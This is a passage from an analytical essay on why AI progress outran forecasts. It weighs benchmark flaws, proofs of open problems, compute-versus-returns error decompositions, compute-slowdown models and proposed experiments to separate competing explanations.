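Benchmarks therefore seem to exaggerate how much work models can reliably do alone, but the progress seems real, because OpenAI's own figures improved quickly too. Between March and October, the odds of success without help nearly tripled for the shorter tasks and more than tripled for the longer ones. This was a large improvement in seven months, though Naam may be right that the 80% figure grew much more slowly than forecasts implied.

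Google's safety report on its latest model, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), found no significant acceleration of AI research as a whole, although AI had taken over some parts of the work.

Epoch AI ran a stricter test by giving six recent models tasks from its own research. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) reports that no model met Epoch's standard for its employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% of the way to that standard and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. More often, models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempt and failed to pick out the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

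One organisation's tasks are a small sample, and an employee's standard is high. But models that tied on the index were 17 points apart on those tasks, so benchmark scores are an unreliable guide to which model will be more useful for a particular job.

The Remote Labor Index covers more kinds of work. It tests AI agents on freelance projects that clients had paid people to do, and measures how often the result is at least as good as the professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

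This is strong evidence against the idea that progress exists mainly on artificial tests. The score rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in 13 months, which someone extrapolating linearly would hardly have expected. That is a rise of 3.3 in log-odds, more than the surprising rise of 2.6 on MATH in 2022. Even so, the best agent fell short of the professional on most projects.

### Proofs of open problems

The mathematical proofs are the clearest examples of results that benchmark flaws cannot explain. The training text could not have contained a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, because none existed. Mathematicians had also chosen the problem long before language models existed, so it was not picked to make them look good, and a computer checked every step of the solution.

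People might still get a false impression if they heard only about the successes. The count by djbinder of the 100 most-mentioned open problems is useful because it includes those that remain unsolved. Successes make up nearly a third of the list, which is more than a handful of lucky results would explain.

Proofs share one bias with ordinary benchmarks because a computer can check both, so proofs are a poor guide to jobs in which success is hard to define. But they are good evidence about mathematics itself, the subject of the worst forecasts.

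Flattering tests therefore explain almost none of the surprise about mathematics. Researchers also misjudged how far models had to go, which made the surprise much larger than the change of pace alone would have. Progress in everyday work should be less surprising than benchmark scores suggest. That may be why most forecasters, though badly wrong about the tests, have so far been about right in expecting little effect on GDP and employment.

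## Evidence that would separate the explanations

Forecasts of AI progress can be too slow because forecasters underestimate how much developers will invest or how much that investment will improve AI. Evidence of the first mistake would support the explanation based on rising spending, and evidence of the second would support the one based on steady returns to computation.

To separate the two, let $g$ be the yearly growth of an input such as training compute, and let $s$ be the return, meaning the progress that each unit of growth produces. A year's progress is $s$ times $g$, so the forecaster misses by

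$$s_{\text{actual}}\,g_{\text{actual}} - s_{\text{expected}}\,g_{\text{expected}} = s_{\text{expected}}\,(g_{\text{actual}}-g_{\text{expected}}) + (s_{\text{actual}}-s_{\text{expected}})\,g_{\text{actual}}$$

On the right, the part before the plus sign is the error about inputs and the part after it is the error about returns.

In an example with invented numbers, a forecaster expects compute to grow about 3.2-fold a year (half of a tenfold increase on a log scale) and each tenfold increase to add 8 points to a capability index, for a gain of 4 points a year. Compute actually grows tenfold a year and each tenfold increase adds 14 points, so the index rises by 14 points a year. Of the 10-point miss, 4 points (8 × 0.5) come from underestimating the growth in compute, and 6 points (6 × 1) come from underestimating the gain from each tenfold increase.

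If we value the extra compute at its actual return instead of the expected one, inputs account for 7 points and returns for 3. Three points move from returns to inputs because they depend on both of the forecaster's mistakes, and arithmetic can't assign them to either one alone.

The split also depends on what counts as an input. Better methods, better data and reinforcement learning count as higher returns if $g$ is training compute, but as inputs if $g$ is effective compute, which is how Cotra's mistake about efficiency was counted.

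### What forecasters recorded

Most surveys recorded only a predicted date or score. A researcher who expected AI to solve a Millennium problem in about 2054 might have expected little growth in compute, or a lot of growth but little improvement from it. Both would produce the same answer, so it is usually unknown which expectation led to the forecast.

A few surveys did ask researchers about compute. In *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), the median forecast gave more than a 75% chance that the growth in compute OpenAI had reported in 2018 would continue for ten years. That growth was about elevenfold a year, while compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. If these experts underestimated progress, it wasn't because they expected too little compute. Many of them did expect modest returns from compute, since nearly half thought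 that even an unlimited amount would less than double the pace of AI research.

AI Impacts' 2023 survey asked researchers how much AI progress would have slowed over the past decade if only half as much of some input had been available. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that respondents thought halving the fall in computing costs would have slowed progress the most, and halving researcher effort or algorithmic progress the least. The differences between inputs were fairly small, and some respondents probably misunderstood the question, since so many of them answered 0% or 100%.

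The 2022 forecasting tournament comes closest to separating the explanations, because participants forecast spending and efficiency as well as results. Hadshar put their answers into the Direct Approach, an Epoch AI model that uses scaling laws to estimate when transformative AI will arrive. The table gives the chance that it arrives by 2070.

| Source of the forecast | Superforecasters | Experts |
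|---|---|---|
| Direct Approach with Epoch's inputs | 76% | 76% |
| Direct Approach with participants' inputs | 53% | 65% |
| Participants' own answer | 3.75% | 16% |

Using the superforecasters' low forecasts for spending and efficiency lowers the model's estimate by 23 percentage points. Their own estimate was another 49 points lower, so most of their disagreement with the model was about something else. They may have expected less from the same compute. They may also have doubted that capable AI would transform the economy as much as the tournament's definition required, which was a rise in world output to at least 15% above its previous record within a year. Nobody knows yet who is right, so these figures break down the disagreement but don't show that either side was wrong.

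Conditional questions would help separate errors about spending from errors about how much spending improves models. A survey could ask what score the best model will get in 2028 if the largest training run costs $1 billion, what score it will get if the run costs $10 billion, and how much the run will cost. Researchers could then measure the error about spending by comparing the predicted cost with the real one, and the error about improvement by comparing the real score with the one predicted for the closest cost.

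The tournament will provide a rough test of the explanations in 2030, when its forecasts of spending, efficiency and artificial general intelligence can be checked. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters gave a 1% chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm by then that artificial general intelligence existed, and domain experts gave 9%.

### Causes that rose together

Even a perfect record of what people expected would not be enough to separate the explanations, because the actual return to each input is also unknown. Compute, methods, data and money all grew during the same years. Epoch AI's figures for November 2026 show training costs growing 3.5-fold a year and compute fivefold. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reports that efficiency has been growing two- to sixfold a year.

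Suppose, for simplicity, that only compute and data matter and that both improve at a constant rate. If an index rises by 14 points a year, compute could account for all of the rise, half of it or none of it, with data accounting for the rest. Past scores fit these three explanations equally well. But if compute stopped growing, the index would rise by 0, 7 or 14 points a year, respectively.

Comparing individual models can give absurd estimates of how fast training efficiency improves. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, took roughly a fifth as much training compute and performed about as well. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calculates that, at this rate, efficiency would improve 5¹² times, or more than 200 million times, in a year. The gap much more likely reflects differences in the two companies' methods and data. Ho and colleagues compared models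 over longer periods, but had too few starting models of different sizes to check whether efficiency gains depend on scale.

Past data also can't show what would have happened otherwise, such as how well a model with ten times GPT-4's compute would have done with the methods of 2023. Occasionally a company releases a better model that was trained with less compute. GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but beat it on several benchmarks, including one of PhD-level science questions. This is good evidence that training compute wasn't the only cause of progress, but OpenAI changed too many other things between the two models for anyone to identify the other causes.

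### What a slowdown in computation could show

A long slowdown in the growth of compute would be more informative. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, calculated how one might affect METR's time horizon, $Y$. They treat the horizon as a function of effective compute, which is training compute $C$ multiplied by efficiency $A$. If a 1% rise in effective compute lengthens the horizon by $\gamma$%, then, with $g$ for each quantity's growth rate on a logarithmic scale,

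$$g_Y = \gamma\,(g_C + g_A)$$

The most important assumption is about where efficiency comes from. Whitfill and colleagues assume that it depends only on the compute $E$ that companies use for experiments, and that improvements get harder to find:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}$$

Dividing by $A$ gives efficiency a growth rate proportional to $E^{\lambda}/A^{\beta}$. This rate stays constant only if the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast, so in the long run $g_A = (\lambda/\beta)\,g_E$. If companies also keep dividing their compute between training and experiments in the same proportions, then

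$$g_Y = \gamma\left(1+\frac{\lambda}{\beta}\right)g_{\text{compute}}$$

Halving the growth rate of compute therefore halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

To estimate $\gamma$, the team compared models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. A tenfold increase in compute lengthened the horizon about 2.8-fold. At that rate, effective compute would have to grow about 14-fold a year for the horizon to double every seven months. After allowing for the growth in training compute, Whitfill and colleagues estimated that efficiency had grown about 3.5-fold a year, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 2 to 37. The estimate of $\gamma$ rests on only two model families, and the gains seemed to level off slightly in the largest models.

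The team then used OpenAI's plans, in which compute grows at about the old rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. Under those plans, models would reach a 50% success rate on month-long tasks in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. They would reach 80% seven years later than the old trend implies. The delays would be longer if the returns to compute are falling.

These dates follow from the assumptions, so they don't test them. The calculation rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI keeps improving its own methods ever faster without more chips. Adding human researchers changes little, since halving the growth of compute then slows the horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%. But the comparison of Llama and Qwen models can show only how the horizon depends on compute, not whether the discovery of new methods also does, which one would need to know to separate the two.

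Later evidence fits the simple rule badly. Whitfill and colleagues assumed a constant trend from 2019 to 2025. In METR's revised figures, however, the time horizon has doubled more than twice as fast since 2024 as over the whole period, and growth in training compute has not sped up to match. Reinforcement learning may have increased the gains from a given amount of compute, or efficiency may have improved for reasons unrelated to compute.

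Another calculation, *How slower does takeoff go with 10x less compute*, estimates that a sudden tenfold cut in an AI company's research compute would slow progress about sixfold, with an 80% interval from 3.5 to 8. The result depends heavily on how a new method's benefits are counted. If a new method makes all past training more valuable, progress slows by about half or less, because better methods keep raising effective compute. If it helps only with training done after its discovery, progress slows much more, because the company has a tenth as much compute to use it on. The second assumption is more realistic, because a company can't retrain its old models without using more compute. The estimate also depends on how much research needs experimental compute, a number taken from a poll of AI researchers.

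A slowdown in compute growth may eventually provide this test without a deliberate experiment. In 2025, Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimated that each tenfold increase in a company's compute adds about a year to the time between planning a project and using the results. Renting a few thousand chips takes almost no time, building a data centre takes one to two years, and building an advanced chip factory takes four or five. On the old trend, OpenAI would have a trillion dollars' worth of computing equipment by about 2030, but longer lead times would delay this until about 2035.

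Companies could keep enlarging their training runs for another year or two by taking compute from other uses. In November 2026, Epoch AI thought the growth in training compute could continue through 2030, so the test may be years away. Its results will also be hard to interpret, because companies short of chips may hire fewer people, while AI does more of the research than before. The clearest evidence would come from companies whose compute growth slowed at different times.

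### A test for each explanation

| Explanation | What it predicts | What would count against it | Has anyone tested it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI did not need to imitate the brain | Models gain new abilities without brain-like methods | Progress stalls until someone adds a brain-like method | Yes for existing abilities, no for the rest |
| More computation kept paying off | Progress slows when compute grows more slowly | Progress keeps its pace through a long slowdown | No |
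| Spending grew more than expected | People who know the true spending forecast results well | Their forecasts are still much too slow | Only roughly, in the 2022 tournament |
| Methods improved | New methods beat old ones on the same data in large models | The advantage disappears in large models | Only in small models |
| Data improved | Old methods do much better with new data in large models | The advantage disappears in large models | Only in small models |
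| Human text supplied skill | Progress is slow where people have recorded little of their work | Fast progress in such a field without a good simulator | Partly: robots fit, self-driving cars fit badly |
| Reinforcement learning added a push | Gains are largest where a computer can check answers | Equal gains without it for the same total compute | Partly, but not at equal compute |
| Forecasts were careless | Forecasters who study the trends do well | Careful forecasters miss by as much | Partly, with mixed results |
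| Tests flattered the models | Scores fall on comparable tasks created after training | Scores hold up | Yes in mathematics, rarely in everyday work |

The experiment that combined old and new methods with old and new data has only been run up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* reports that the sum of one effect for the methods and one for the data explained 88% of the variation in test scores, so neither effect seemed to depend much on the other. If this also held for large models, it would be reasonable to credit each with a share of the progress.

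Large models might well behave differently. The leading ones train on up to 100 times as much text per parameter as the standard recommendation, and with strict filtering they would have to train on the same pages dozens of times.

A useful start would be four training runs of 10²² FLOP each, one for each pairing of 2019 or 2025 methods with 2019 or 2025 data. At 20 tokens per parameter, each run would need about 180 billion tokens. The 2019 dataset has only 9 billion, so it would have to be repeated 20 times, and the experiment would test the amount of data as well as its quality. The older methods might also become unstable at this size. If training with an old method fails at any amount of compute, the new method's compute-equivalent gain has no finite value.

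Testing how much reinforcement learning contributed would require comparing models with and without it that used the same total compute. Epoch AI lists one estimate that early reasoning models were about ten times as efficient on MATH and on a test of difficult science questions. But companies publish too little about the compute they use after pretraining for anyone to calculate a reliable trend.

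The role of human text is easier to test by limiting a model's training text. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes TypewriterLM, a 7-billion-parameter model trained only on text written up to 1913. Researchers could train a model like this further with reinforcement learning and see whether it can work out later discoveries, such as general relativity, which Einstein published in 1915. If it could, and no later text had slipped into its training, that would show that a model can go far beyond the human knowledge it started with. A failure would be much weaker evidence, because the model is small by current standards.

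The same work shows a problem with testing models on newer material. Ten models and variants, with cutoff dates from 1875 to 2023, needed between 19% and 42% more bits to predict text from after their cutoffs than text from before. Llama 3.1 has a 2023 cutoff, and its predictions worsened as much as those of a model with a 1930 cutoff. Some decline is therefore normal, and a lower score on new problems doesn't prove that a model had memorised the old ones. A fair test needs old and new tasks that people find equally difficult.

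### Whether imitation was unnecessary or only not needed so far

A single success is enough to show that an ability doesn't require imitating the brain, whatever neuroscience later discovers. For example, an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, so writing proofs at that level doesn't require an AI that copies the brain.

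The evidence that AI can advance without imitating the brain is weaker for abilities that models still lack, such as learning an unfamiliar job over many months. For these, it shows only that developers have not needed imitation so far. Imitation would be unnecessary for general intelligence if a system built without brain-like methods could do everything people can, including learning as they do. If progress stopped for years and resumed only after someone added a learning rule taken from the brain, that would suggest imitation is necessary, though another method might still have worked.

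Comparisons at equal compute show whether imitating the brain is useful, not whether it is necessary. *The Dragon Hatchling* (2025) describes a brain-inspired language model made of artificial neurons that interact locally. The model performed about as well as a GPT-2-style transformer with the same training data and number of parameters, from 10 million to 1 billion. If such a model needed only a hundredth of a transformer's compute at large scale, imitating the brain would still have been unnecessary to achieve what transformers can do, but developers would have wasted a lot of money by not doing it.

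A long run of failures would be harder to interpret, because the brain may use a rule that nobody has thought of. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026), a review of learning rules, concludes that strictly local rules, which a brain could more plausibly use, still scale much less well than backpropagation. One rule inspired by the branches of neurons did about as well as backpropagation on small image datasets, but it has no reported results on the full ImageNet dataset or on anything like a GPT model.

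Even conclusive results of this kind would not show that researchers forecast slow progress because they believed AI had to imitate the brain. To test that, a survey would have to ask researchers how their forecast dates would change if they learned that AI needed nothing more from neuroscience.

### Which explanations stay hard to separate

It may never be possible to say how much of the gain came from compute and how much from methods, because the benefit of some methods depends on the amount of compute. Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's advantage grows with compute. Similarly, Epoch AI says reasoning training would probably have been wasted on a model as weak as GPT-2.

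Spending and returns are hard to separate because good results attracted money. If a forecaster expected little spending because returns looked poor, the formula would count that mistake as an error about inputs, even though it came from misjudging returns.

The contributions of human text and reinforcement learning are also hard to separate. Researchers can measure how much reinforcement learning improves a pretrained model, but that improvement depends on what the model learned from pretraining on human text, and would be much smaller without it.

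How much progress to expect next depends on which explanation is right. If most progress came from compute, it should slow when companies can no longer add chips as quickly. Anthropic and OpenAI have been increasing their compute faster than the world as a whole, but within a few years they may use so much of the world's supply that their growth depends on total chip production, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. If most progress came from better data, a chip shortage would matter less, and companies could keep improving their models by writing better training problems. If it came mainly from recorded human skill, fields with few such records should continue to lag.

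How a forecaster should correct a past error depends on its cause. Someone who underestimated only spending should revise the spending forecast and keep the same estimate of what compute can do, while someone who underestimated the returns to compute should expect more from every future increase in it, even if spending grows as planned.

The forecasts differ most if AI takes over AI research. Cunningham and colleagues explain that a shortage of one input can hold back progress if other inputs can't easily replace it. If every good idea needs a large experiment, a million automated researchers would spend most of their time waiting for chips. If small experiments or better data are usually enough, progress could speed up enormously with the chips companies already have. In its review, Epoch AI considers strong bottlenecks more likely, but still gives roughly a 15% chance that automated research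 would improve efficiency 100,000-fold in a year.
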